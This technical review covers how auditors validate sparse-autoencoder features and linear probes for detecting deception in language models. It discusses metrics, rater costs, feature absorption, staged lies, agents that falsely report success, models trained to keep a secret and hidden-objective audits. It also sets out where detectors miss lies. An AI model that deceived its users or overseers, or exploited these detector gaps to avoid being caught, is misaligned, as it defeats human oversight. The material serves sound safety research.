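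Most studies show raters the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues graded about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including weak activations, which matched the labels less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to use for particular parts.

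The researchers suggest several reasons. A weak activation may mean that the model is less confident that the concept is there, or that the text is only loosely related to it. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that strong activations don't reveal. They weren't very concerned, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a good argument if the goal is to explain behaviour, but an auditor who counts every firing will count the weak ones too. The researchers chose these four features for their plain meanings, so the ratings don't describe a typical feature.

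Suppose reviewers had read only the 20 strongest of the 200 firings in the auditor's log, and all 20 were deceptive. The formula for a clean run would put precision at 86 percent or more, but the true figure is 75 percent. The formula assumes a random sample of firings, and the errors here are concentrated among the weak ones. If reviewers had read the 50 strongest and all were deceptive, the bound would rise to 94 percent, even further from the true figure.

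The auditor can avoid the problem by reading every firing of a rare feature. For a common feature, the auditor can sample from each band of activation strength and weight each band by its number of firings.

Precision also looks too high if the rater tests a label on the same texts used to write it, because the label may describe a pattern that those texts share only by chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses one set of articles to write labels and another to test them, with about 500,000 tokens in each. One language model writes the labels, and another tests each label on up to 50 firings from across the range of strengths and 50 random silent examples. The test also includes up to 50 harder examples, where the feature is silent but a similar feature fires.

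These are sensible precautions, but 500,000 tokens is a small sample for a rare feature. A feature that fires once in a million tokens has a 61 percent chance of never firing in a sample that size, and a feature must fire about once in 10,000 tokens to provide 50 firings. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores each label on eight texts of 128 tokens. Even if the feature fired on all eight and the label fitted each time, the lower bound on precision would be 69 percent. Eight texts per feature may be enough to compare whole dictionaries, because the paper averages over 1,000 features, but they are too few to validate a single feature.

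### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) compared 18 metrics and put nearly all such tests into one framework, which they call NeuronEval. Each unit of data gets two numbers, one for how strongly the feature fires and one for whether the concept is present. A metric turns the two resulting lists of numbers into a score. Studies differ in which metric they use, who judges whether the concept is present, what counts as a unit, and which dataset they use.

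The researchers then damage a correct label in two ways and check whether each metric's score falls:

- The missing-labels test deletes half of the "concept present" judgements at random. The label is now too narrow, like "black cat" for a feature that fires on all cats. Precision drops to 50 percent and sensitivity stays at 100.
- The extra-labels test adds random "concept present" judgements until there are twice as many. The label is now too broad, like "animal" for a feature that fires only on dogs. Sensitivity drops to 50 percent and precision stays at 100.

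(These figures are for a feature that matches its label perfectly.) A metric passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90 percent of neurons in both tests, on real networks and on simulated neurons. Five of the 18 pass. In terms of the four cells a, b, c and d, two of them are

IoU = a / (a + b + c)

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

IoU stands for intersection over union, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. The third measure is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. The fourth is their cosine similarity, which is calculated the same way but without first subtracting each list's average. The fifth, AUPRC, is the area under the curve that plots precision against sensitivity as the threshold changes.

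AUC, a popular metric that fails, is the probability that a random unit on which the feature fires has a higher concept score than a random silent unit, with ties counting half. The table gives the share of real neurons for which each score fell. As before, it uses "precision" for the paper's recall and "sensitivity" for the paper's precision.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
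| Precision (top-activation check) | 99 percent | 0 percent |
| Sensitivity | 46 percent | 99.8 percent |
| AUC | 95 percent | 59 percent |
| Correlation on top-and-random samples | 88 percent | 60 percent |
| Correlation on all units | 99 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Cosine similarity | 99 percent | 99 percent |
| AUPRC | 96 percent | 99 percent |
| IoU | 94 percent | 99.8 percent |
| F1 | 94 percent | 99.8 percent |

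Checking only the top activations fails the extra-labels test completely. The rater never sees inputs on which the feature doesn't fire, so a label that is far too broad, such as "deception" for the feature that fires only on betrayals in crime fiction, scores as well as the right one.

Top-and-random sampling, which takes half of the sample from strong activations and half at random, was meant to help with this. Templeton and colleagues used a version of it to compare 100 of their features with 100 neurons. But correlation, which passes on the full data, fails on these samples.

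### Why rarity makes the failures worse

Take a feature that matches its label perfectly, then replace the label with one that covers twice as many units. The correct label scores 1 on every metric. The broad one scores as follows:

| Metric | Feature fires on 1 unit in 10 | Feature fires on 1 unit in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.99995 |
| Correlation | 0.67 | 0.71 |
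| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The label is equally wrong in both columns, but for the rare feature AUC is almost perfect. Nearly all units are silent and lack the concept, and any label for something rare gets those right. IoU and F1 leave out cell d, where these units fall, so they don't have this problem. Correlation does use cell d, but when both the feature and the concept are rare it is close to

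√(precision × sensitivity)

which here is √(1 × 0.5), or 0.71.

Rarity affects top-and-random sampling in a different way. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 top units and 25 random ones. The broad label's mistakes are all on silent units, so they can appear only in the random half. If the feature fires on a share r of units, the broad label wrongly covers another share r, and the chance that the random half contains at least one such unit is

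1 − (1 − r)^25

This simple formula closely matches their simulations:

| Firing rate | Chance of including a mistake | Simulations in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93 percent | 93 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 22 percent | 23 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25 percent | 0.1 percent |

The auditor's deception feature fires in 1 conversation in 50,000. The random half would need about 150,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one mistake of this kind.

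Real labels may not go wrong at random, so the researchers repeated the extra-labels test on an image dataset, replacing each correct label with the next broader category in a standard hierarchy of English words. The five good metrics passed again. AUC did better than it had with random errors but still missed about half of the broad labels.

They also tested the metrics on neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 means every correct label outscores every incorrect one, correlation averaged 0.88, precision alone 0.67, and correlation on top-and-random samples 0.66. Cosine similarity scored 0.87, but it did far worse in a separate test when the researchers added a constant to every activation. That weakness matters less for SAE features, which are zero nearly all the time.

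Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. A metric can pass and still be useless if the judgements behind it are wrong.

### Choosing which examples raters see

The good metrics require judgements on silent units, most of which are uninformative. Human studies have mostly measured precision because it is much cheaper. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) set out to use paid raters to measure correlation at a reasonable cost.

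The study tested neurons in two image models, using about 50,000 images. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw 15 images at a time and selected those that showed the concept. Each 15-image task cost 6 cents, so having three people judge every image would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label.

Judging a random subset of images saves work but fails for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1 image in 1,000, a random sample of 90 images has a 91 percent chance of containing no examples of it. Every judgement is then zero, and the correlation is undefined.

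The researchers used importance sampling instead. As the theory recommends, the proposal distribution favours the images that contribute most to the correlation, which are mainly those that activate the neuron and show the concept. Nobody knows which images show the concept until raters have judged them, so the researchers used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, to make a cheap guess. The probability of choosing image i is proportional to

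|Aᵢ × Cᵢ + 0.001|

where Aᵢ is the neuron's activation and Cᵢ is the SigLIP score, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The small constant helps keep every image in play. Afterwards they weighted each judgement to correct for the uneven sampling.

They tested this in simulations with known labels, and then with real raters on five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards. In both cases, importance sampling was as accurate as random sampling while using about a thirtieth as many images. Sampling by activation alone did worse than importance sampling but much better than random sampling, so it is a reasonable fallback when no easily computed concept score is available.

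### Combining the judgements of unreliable raters

For the five test neurons, nine people judged each of 300 images. Raters needed more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 percent to take part, but they were still wrong 13 percent of the time when compared with the dataset's own labels. If 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard, raters with this error rate would correctly pick out about 44 of them and wrongly pick about 6,500 others.

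Taking a majority vote helps, but it ignores how rare the concept is. The researchers used Bayes' rule instead. If each rater errs independently with probability η, then

odds that the concept is present = prior odds × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes votes − no votes)

With η at 13 percent, each extra yes vote multiplies the odds that the image is a case by 6.7. Two yes votes therefore raise a prior probability of 1 percent to only 31 percent, and a prior of 50 percent to 98 percent. A majority vote would count the image as a definite case at either prior.

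The best version takes each image's prior from SigLIP and reached the same accuracy as the other methods at about a fifth of the cost. With a prior of 1 percent for every image, Bayes' rule did about as well as a majority vote, so the saving came mainly from combining SigLIP's priors with the raters' answers.

Together, the two methods cut the cost of the main study by a factor of about 150, from an estimated $108,000 to $720 for the same accuracy. The study covered 100 neurons from each of two models, with five labels per neuron from different labelling methods. Two raters judged 90 images for each of the 1,000 neuron-label pairs, at 72 cents per pair. In the earlier tests, correlations measured on a budget of this size were off by about 12 percent on average with the SigLIP prior and 16 percent without it.

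The scores were low. The best labelling method averaged a correlation of about 0.19, and methods that used large language models did no better than some simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because the language-model methods write labels from the strongest activations, which makes the labels too specific to fit weaker activations.

The best method may have had an advantage because it used SigLIP to produce its labels, and SigLIP also selected the images and supplied the priors. The method still came first with the uniform prior, which is reassuring, but SigLIP had selected the images in that comparison too.

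### Whether the saving carries over to rare language features

Nobody should assume a 30-fold saving for a deception feature, because the study covered only image models and several things would have to hold.

The method needs a score that takes little compute and recognises the concept, even in texts where the feature doesn't fire. SigLIP recognises lizards well. A language model could score conversations for deception, but if it gives subtle lies very low scores, the estimate will leave them out, as happens with any proposal distribution that misses a kind of event. The log must also contain enough real cases, because sampling can only select conversations already in it.

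The sampling rule may also need to change. Suppose a feature fires with equal strength on 100 texts in a million, and its label fits those 100 texts and 100 others. Even if the cheap score is perfect, the rule takes 99.8 percent of its draws from texts on which the feature fires and only about 1 in 10,000 from the 100 texts it misses. In 90 draws, the chance of including any of those missed texts is below 1 percent. The estimated correlation would be close to 1, when the true value is 0.71. This was probably less of a problem for the image neurons, whose activations vary more gradually.

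The stratified design described earlier is a better plan for a rare feature. Reviewers read all of the feature's firings, then sample texts where it doesn't fire, drawing more from those that the easily computed score flags.

Finally, raters must be able to judge the concept accurately. If they err 13 percent of the time on concepts like lizards, they probably err more often on deception, which even specialists find hard to define. Oikarinen and colleagues note that concepts requiring specialist knowledge may need expert raters, who would cost far more than 6 cents per task. The pooling formula also assumes that raters err independently, so if the same misleading conversation fooled two raters, their agreement would count as strong evidence.

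### How researchers score safety features in practice

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the largest collections of labelled safety features. The team trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, and published labels for 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. The labels don't cover deception, but the paper lists deceptive alignment as a possible extension.

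They first filter the features using 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contains a risky concept, and the other is a rewrite that removes the concept with as few other changes as possible. A feature passes if at least three quarters of the queries on which it fires contain the concept and it fires on more than a fifth of the queries that contain it. These fractions are precision and sensitivity as defined here, but measured on a sample where half the queries are risky.

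As in any case-control sample, the precision doesn't carry over to ordinary use. A feature that barely passes has a sensitivity of 20 percent and fires on about 7 percent of the rewritten queries. If it fired equally often on harmless text in a log where the concept appears in 1 query in 1,000, its precision would be 0.3 percent. The real precision is probably higher, because the rewrites are deliberately close to the risky originals and the feature likely fires less often on ordinary harmless text.

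The sensitivity threshold can also remove the features that matter most to this kind of audit. If a feature fires on every query about one unusual form of a crime and on no others, and that form makes up 5 percent of the category's queries, the filter discards the feature.

A language model then writes a label for each remaining feature. To score the label, another model uses it to predict where the feature will fire in a set of texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Predicting for eight segments of each text instead of for every token cut the text the model had to generate by 55 percent, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the token-level ones. As a check, Weng and colleagues also had people label activations for 200 randomly chosen features.

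Correlation is one of the metrics that pass both NeuronEval tests. But in the comparison of scoring methods, the texts came from bins of activation strength, with up to 20 from each bin. If the feature fires somewhere in every text, the score mainly measures whether the label identifies the right part of the text. It then provides little information about texts that contain the concept but on which the feature does not fire.

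The researchers treat a label as interpretable if its score is above 0.2. This is a low threshold, because by the approximation above, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with precision and sensitivity of 20 percent each, or with perfect precision and a sensitivity of 4 percent. The approximation is rough because real activations vary in strength. The score also depends on which model writes the labels. DeepSeek-R1's labels averaged 0.33 and 80 percent of them passed, while QwQ-32B's averaged 0.19 and 43 percent passed.

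One of their case studies shows that a feature with a relatively good score can miss an obvious case. They asked the model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each, and recorded three features whose labels all scored above 0.4. The features generally fired on these sites, but all three barely fired for onlyfans.com, even though the model confidently answered that it was for adult content. The researchers suggest that the model may have relied on other features, or that its internal association between the site and explicit content is weak.

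### When the feature is at fault

A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help people tell these two cases apart, and applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, the tool shows 20 texts, five from each quarter of the range of activation strengths, along with labels from three language models and three automatic scores for each label.

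Three experts each spent about two hours with it and made between 138 and 168 judgements. A classifier then extended each expert's judgements to the remaining features. By these estimates, 45 to 51 percent of the features had labels that described them well. Another 43 to 46 percent fired on texts with no coherent pattern, which Kim and colleagues call noisy activation. For most of the rest, the labels left out a pattern in the wording or context. Rewriting labels would therefore fix only a small share of the failures.

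Automatic scores were poor at detecting the noisy features. One author, with help from a language model, carefully classified 233 features as a reference. A rule that relied only on scores classified 58 percent of the noisy features as well explained and recognised 10 percent as noisy. The experts, counting the classifier's extensions of their results, recognised between 67 and 87 percent. The comparison may overstate the experts' advantage, because the rule accepted average scores as low as 0.35 on metrics where random guessing gets 0.5. Still, an auditor who accepts a feature because its label scored well could easily be relying on noise.

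Across all five categories, each expert's results had an average F1 of about 0.4 against the reference, only slightly above the 0.36 for the scores alone. The experts' own judgements had an F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's extensions. These figures may understate accuracy on the whole dictionary, because the tool directs experts to ambiguous features first, so the reference set contains many of them. But the estimate that about half of the features are well explained is rough, because it rests almost entirely on the classifier.

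The order in which people see the evidence also matters. One expert read a summary of the labels before the example texts, then looked again for the patterns the labels described and changed three judgements in the labels' favour. The other two read the texts first and did not do this. An auditor could ask reviewers to write down what the texts that activate a deception feature have in common before showing them the word "deception".

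Another failure was rare, affecting at most 57 features, but raters can't detect it by looking at one feature at a time. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. An expert found the gap only by comparing the two features. A deception feature could have a similar gap if another feature fires in its place on some lies, so the auditor should also examine the features whose directions are closest to it.

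## Controlled tests: finding the cases a feature misses

Most logs contain too few examples of a rare concept for raters to find the ones its feature misses by reading. A controlled test produces examples on purpose. Researchers have asked language models to write them, put models in situations where they lie, and trained models to keep secrets. Because the researchers know which texts contain the concept, they can count how many of those texts the feature does not fire on.

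### Writing new texts for a feature

Tian and colleagues designed a test that doesn't use the feature's label. For each feature, they did the following:

1. They ran the SAE on 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 excerpts on which the feature fired. Ten were the strongest, and they drew the other five at random, favouring stronger activations. Each excerpt kept ten tokens on either side of the firing.
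2. They showed the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and asked for new texts with the same shared traits. This gave ten texts per feature.
3. They ran the new texts through the original model and its SAE. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of the ten on which it fired.

The researchers deliberately left out the label. When they added automatic descriptions to the request, the new texts activated the feature less often, apparently because the descriptions were too general. Without a label, a low score reflects the feature itself rather than a badly worded description.

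The test was run on an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the features that could be tested, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test of interpretability, but 82 of these (6 percent) fired on at most half of their new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Chance explains little of this, because if all 1,347 had a true sensitivity of 90 percent, only about two would fire on five or fewer of ten texts.

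Some features might have failed to fire because GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad texts. To check, people judged 62 new texts on which a feature had not fired, mixed with 24 real excerpts and 16 texts written for unrelated features, without knowing which was which. They rated 79 percent of the 62 texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's own examples, compared with 83 percent of the real excerpts. With samples this small, the gap could be as large as 22 percentage points, but the judges considered only one of the 62 texts unrelated. The texts may still explain a few low scores. Eight well-described features never fired on their new texts, and three of them may have failed to fire because the texts opened with the triggering words, which left no context before them.

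Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 92–94 percent in SAEs with 65,000 features to 85–87 percent in SAEs with a million. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features fire. This complicates audits because rare concepts tend to get their own features only in large dictionaries.

### What the test can say about a rare feature

Tian and colleagues dropped any feature that fired fewer than 15 times in the 2 million tokens, or about once per 133,000 tokens. They also dropped features that failed to fire on more than a tenth of their shortened excerpts. Together, the filters removed 79 percent of the 10,000 features sampled from the million-feature SAE.

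A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens would fire an average of 0.2 times in their sample. Collecting 15 firings takes 150 million tokens on average, and about 220 million for a 95 percent chance of getting at least 15. That is 110 times as much text as they used, but an SAE can scan it without anyone reading it. The auditor's deception feature fires only a tenth as often, but the auditor already has 200 firings from the log.

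The filter on shortened excerpts is a more serious problem, and it removes most of the features lost. Whether "all tests passed" is a lie may depend on something that happened thousands of tokens earlier. A feature that responds to that history would not fire on an excerpt of about 21 tokens, so the filter would discard it. Across 112 smaller SAEs, removing such features raised average sensitivity from 83 to 98 percent. Some of that increase is a fair correction, since a feature that needs a long context can't fire on short new texts either. But an auditor looking for deception probably cares about these features, and would have to generate whole conversations to test them.

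If the auditor does this and the feature fires on all ten texts, the formula for a clean run gives a sensitivity of at least 74 percent. But texts from a single request to one language model are likely to resemble each other, so ten of them may provide less information than ten independent ones. Generating more takes little effort, and it makes sense to vary the requests and the models.

The bound applies only to texts like the feature's own examples. If the feature fires on betrayals in crime fiction, the new texts will be more crime fiction, and even a perfect score won't show whether the feature fires when a chat model lies to its users. A low score still counts against any use of the feature. The auditor can repeat the test with texts written from the label alone. If the feature fires on imitations of its examples but not on texts written to fit the label "deception", the label is too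 broad.

### Feature absorption

Some false negatives follow a pattern that collecting more firings or more imitations won't reveal. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE feature for Gemma 2 2B that fires on tokens starting with the letter S but not on "short", which has its own feature. They call this feature absorption because the specific feature fires in place of the general one.

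It happens because training rewards sparsity. Suppose that a general concept has direction g and a specific one has direction s, that both have length 1 and are perpendicular, and that the specific concept never occurs without the general one. When both are present, the SAE has to rebuild g + s. It can fire two features at strength 1, for a total activation of 2. Or it can give the specific feature the direction

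(g + s) / √2

and fire it alone at strength √2, or 1.41. Both options rebuild the vector perfectly, but the penalty on total activation is lower for the second. Training therefore favours an SAE whose general feature goes silent whenever the specific one fires.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data with four known features. One occurred in 25 percent of examples, and another in 5 percent, always together with the first. The SAE learned a version of the first feature that fired only when the second was absent, so its precision was perfect but its sensitivity was 80 percent. When all four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each correctly.

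In the language model, they checked that the "short" feature carried the information about the letter S. They trained a linear probe to recognise tokens that start with S and compared its direction with those of the two features. The "short" feature overlapped with the probe only about a fifth as much as the general feature did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting it to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. After they removed the part of the feature that overlapped with the probe, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

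They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries. The measured rates are probably too low, because the method counts only cases in which the general feature does not fire at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

A deception feature could have the same kind of gap. If the dictionary also contains a feature for faked test results, the deception feature may not fire on those lies. Every firing that reviewers read would still be on real deception, and a language model imitating those firings would have no faked test results to copy. The feature for words beginning with "sta" that didn't fire on "state" probably has this kind of gap.

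To find such gaps, the auditor needs deceptive transcripts from some other source, sorted by type. If faked test results make up 5 percent of the lies in a mixed test set, a set of 59 lies has a 95 percent chance of including at least one, but a single miss among 59 looks like noise. Grouping the lies by type makes the pattern visible, because a feature that catches 90 percent of lies in general would miss all three lies in a group of three by chance only once in a thousand times.

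Language can cause gaps too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for the phrase "living room" that identified English sentences containing it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge feature did fire in several languages, so an auditor can't assume either result and has to test each language that is common in the log.

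### Staged lies and their controls

Staged deception is a form of case-control sampling, so it requires honest transcripts from the same situation as well as lies. Studies have often been careful about collecting only one of these.

DeLeeuw and colleagues found that most deception features didn't fire during lies in the Secret Agenda game, but their main text doesn't report how many lies they examined. If a feature failed to fire on all of ten lies, that would still be compatible with a sensitivity of 26 percent. The main text also doesn't report how often the same features fire when a player tells the truth. Honest games are hard to collect because the most capable models lied in every game. One remedy would be to give the model a role with nothing to hide and have the other players ask it the same question.

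A second experiment in the same paper used 149 prompts about insider trading. The researchers compared a Llama model's SAE activations when it carried out a trade with those when it refused, and the two groups separated clearly. The features that differed most were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and trade-execution code. A reply that places an order naturally contains this kind of content whether or not the trade is illegal, so legal trades would have been a better control than refusals.

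*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has more carefully designed controls. AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning an Amazon order or clearing out an inbox. Each of 477 tasks puts the agent under pressure, such as a limit on searches or a corrupted file, and has a matching version without the pressure. A language model compares what the agent told the user with the record of what it did. An agent that fails and admits it counts as honest, so a detector can't score well just by recognising failure.

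Zhang and colleagues tested a linear probe on 37 transcripts that contained an explicit false claim and 295 that did not. Its AUC was 0.979, but its sensitivity depends heavily on how many false alarms the auditor will accept:

| False-positive rate per turn | False claims caught | Honest 16-turn transcripts with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 7 of 37 (19 percent) | 15 percent |
| 2 percent | 21 of 37 (57 percent) | 28 percent |
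| 5 percent | 37 of 37 (100 percent) | 56 percent |

The last column assumes that false alarms on different turns are independent, and uses the benchmark's average length of 16 turns. Real false alarms probably cluster, which would lower the figures. Even so, the threshold that catches everything could flag a large share of honest transcripts. The 95 percent interval for the first row's sensitivity is also wide, from about 9 to 34 percent. Even if the probe raised no false alarms on the 295 honest transcripts, that would not establish a false-positive rate below about 1 percent per transcript.

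The transcripts came from Google's Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processed the same text. The result shows that a second model's activations can help detect false claims in a transcript, much as a language-model judge does, but not that the deceiving model's own activations would reveal the deception.

Replaying another model's lies may sometimes be the only option. The judge found deception in 25 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's transcripts but in none of Claude Opus 5's 472. An auditor can't collect enough lies from a model like Claude Opus 5 with transcripts like these to measure a feature's sensitivity.

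### Probes that learn one kind of lie

A linear probe needs labelled lies for training as well as for testing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how many in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, using transcripts in which four open models had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive about simple factual statements. Probes that could read one layer of the model's activations reached an average AUC of 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Probes without access to activations reached 0.90 with 3,000.

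A few hundred examples therefore help a lot with that kind of lie. But even with the most data and full access, the probes' average AUC fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it would not normally give, the AUC was close to 0.5, no better than guessing.

More data could make this worse. Performance on new kinds of lie held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined slightly, while performance on the original kind kept rising. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe partly learns to recognise an instruction to lie. Their 3,000 transcripts also came from only about 315 different statements, so they offer much less variety than 3,000 transcripts from separate statements would.

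Training on a mixture of lies doesn't reliably fix this. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compared training on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three, and the mixture was never the best choice. On replies in which a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, several probes had an AUC of around 0.14, far below the 0.5 expected from chance, because they consistently scored the honest replies as more deceptive.

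Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published an influential test of this approach in 2025. As *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes it, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceived without being told to. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-examined these probes, looking for cases in which they confuse lying with playing a role. One probe's scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 across its tests. A single sensitivity figure for "deception" is therefore close to meaningless unless the auditor states which situations the lies came from.

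### Whether SAE features help when examples are scarce

SAE features might do best when labelled examples are scarce, because training a probe means finding the right direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, while an SAE supplies a list of candidates. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent.

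For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with SAE-based methods among the options and once without. Adding SAE methods produced no meaningful improvement on average at any amount of data or degree of imbalance. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2 percent of the tasks.

That comparison used only the last token of each text. When the researchers took each feature's maximum over the whole text, the SAE features' share of wins rose to 19.6 percent, but it fell to 8.7 percent once the ordinary probes could also use every token. An earlier study had reported a small advantage for SAE features, which Kantamneni and colleagues think may have come from a weak comparison of this sort.

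SAE features did better in one case that matters for audits, where many of the training labels appeared to be wrong. The researchers suspected errors in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and labels from a panel of three language models differed from the dataset's for about 25 percent of the sentences. On the sentences that appeared to be mislabelled, a single SAE feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the dataset's labels. The SAE was trained without those labels, so it could not learn their errors. If judges often mislabel deception, a feature could be a useful check on a probe trained on their labels.

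But even the most unbalanced of these tasks had 5 percent positives. If one conversation in 100,000 is deceptive, deceptive conversations are 5,000 times rarer than that. The results give an auditor good reason to train a linear probe alongside any SAE feature, but they don't show which of the two would produce fewer false alarms in a real log.

### Models with planted secrets

When a lie is staged, it can be unclear whether the model was deceiving anyone or just following the script. Researchers can reduce that doubt by training a secret into the model. In one dataset used in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, fine-tuning had taught the models a user's gender and an instruction not to reveal it. If a model denies knowing the gender but shows elsewhere that it does, the denial is a lie.

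Probes trained on other lies detected almost none of this. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a standard linear probe had an AUC of 0.40 or 0.56, depending on the layer, and caught 8 to 10 percent of the lies at its default threshold. A probe trained on half of the secret-keeping examples separated the other half perfectly, though it had an easier task because it read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. The model's activations contained the information, but finding it took examples of that particular secret, which nobody would have in a real audit.

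SAE features gave similar results to raw activations. On Gemma-2-27B, a probe trained on other lies had an AUC of 0.46 on the same secret with SAE features and 0.51 with raw activations. With matching examples, the AUCs were 0.78 and 0.77.

A planted secret can also test the whole audit rather than one detector. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game in which teams had to discover a goal that researchers had trained into a model. A team with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send the model messages did not. The successful team could search the training data as well as study the model, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

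In such games the sample size is the number of models with planted objectives, however many transcripts each team reads. If an auditing method found the hidden objective in ten models out of ten, we could be 95 percent confident that its success rate on similar models is at least 74 percent. Most of the uncertainty would be about which models count as similar, since a goal that a model picks up by accident in training may leave different traces from one that researchers put there.

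### Choosing a feature and testing it on the same data

A useless feature can look good if an auditor tests it on the same staged and planted lies used to choose it, and auditors may reuse them because such lies are hard to collect. Suppose the auditor has 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts and an SAE with 131,000 features, none of them related to deception. If the features vary independently and smoothly across transcripts, their AUCs will spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the best will reach about 0.68. With only 20 transcripts of each kind, the best will reach nearly 0.9. In both cases, the chosen feature's expected AUC on new transcripts is 0.5.

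DeLeeuw and colleagues chose their insider-trading features by ranking 65,000 features on the difference between the two groups, then plotted the separation on the same transcripts. Some of that separation is probably real, because the top features concern trading, but the plots can't show how much.

Testing the chosen feature on fresh transcripts solves this, but when many features are under test, a method called model-X knockoffs can avoid splitting the data. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to SAEs. For each feature, the method generates a fake copy, the knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but is generated without looking at the labels. A single classifier then trains on all the originals and knockoffs together. Each feature gets the score

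W = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the knockoff|

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with scores below −t is therefore a good estimate of how many useless ones have scores above t. The method picks the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

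and keeps every feature with a score of at least t. Here q is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar tested 512 features of a small language model, Pythia-70M, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, to see which carry information about whether a review is positive. With q at 10 percent, the method kept 129. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally large negative scores. The method limits false discoveries among the features it keeps, but it may reject useful ones for lack of data, so the result doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent carry no relevant signal.

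The method has several drawbacks for rare features. Enkhbayar started with 32,768 features and kept the 512 with the highest average activation, which would exclude nearly any feature that fires on a handful of inputs in millions. The knockoffs also came from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas a rare feature is zero almost all the time, so its knockoff would be easy to tell apart from the original and the guarantee might fail. Finally, because of the 1 in the numerator, any list the method selects must contain at least ten features when q is 10 percent, or at least 20 when q is 5 percent. The method can produce a reliable list, but it can't validate a single deception feature, which requires fresh transcripts.

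### What causal tests add

Firing counts show only when a feature is active. A causal test can show whether the model uses the feature's information, because it changes the feature's activation and measures the effect on the model's output. Chanin and colleagues needed such a test to show that the "short" feature carried the first letter, since counting firings would only have shown that it fires on the word "short".

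DeLeeuw and colleagues tested whether deception features in Llama 3.3 70B cause it to lie. They found features whose labels related to deception and turned them down as far as the tool allowed, but the model still lied about its role in a game. Turning features up didn't stop the lying either. Turning down a banana feature with the same tool did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method can work. The deception labels may have been wrong, or lying may depend on many features at once, so that changing one makes little difference.

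This kind of test needs little data. If the model lies in ten games out of ten with a feature turned down, its lying rate is at least 74 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is enough to reject the idea that the feature is necessary for lying in that game. Rare features are harder to test because setting a feature to zero has no effect on texts where it doesn't fire, so the auditor must first find texts where it does.

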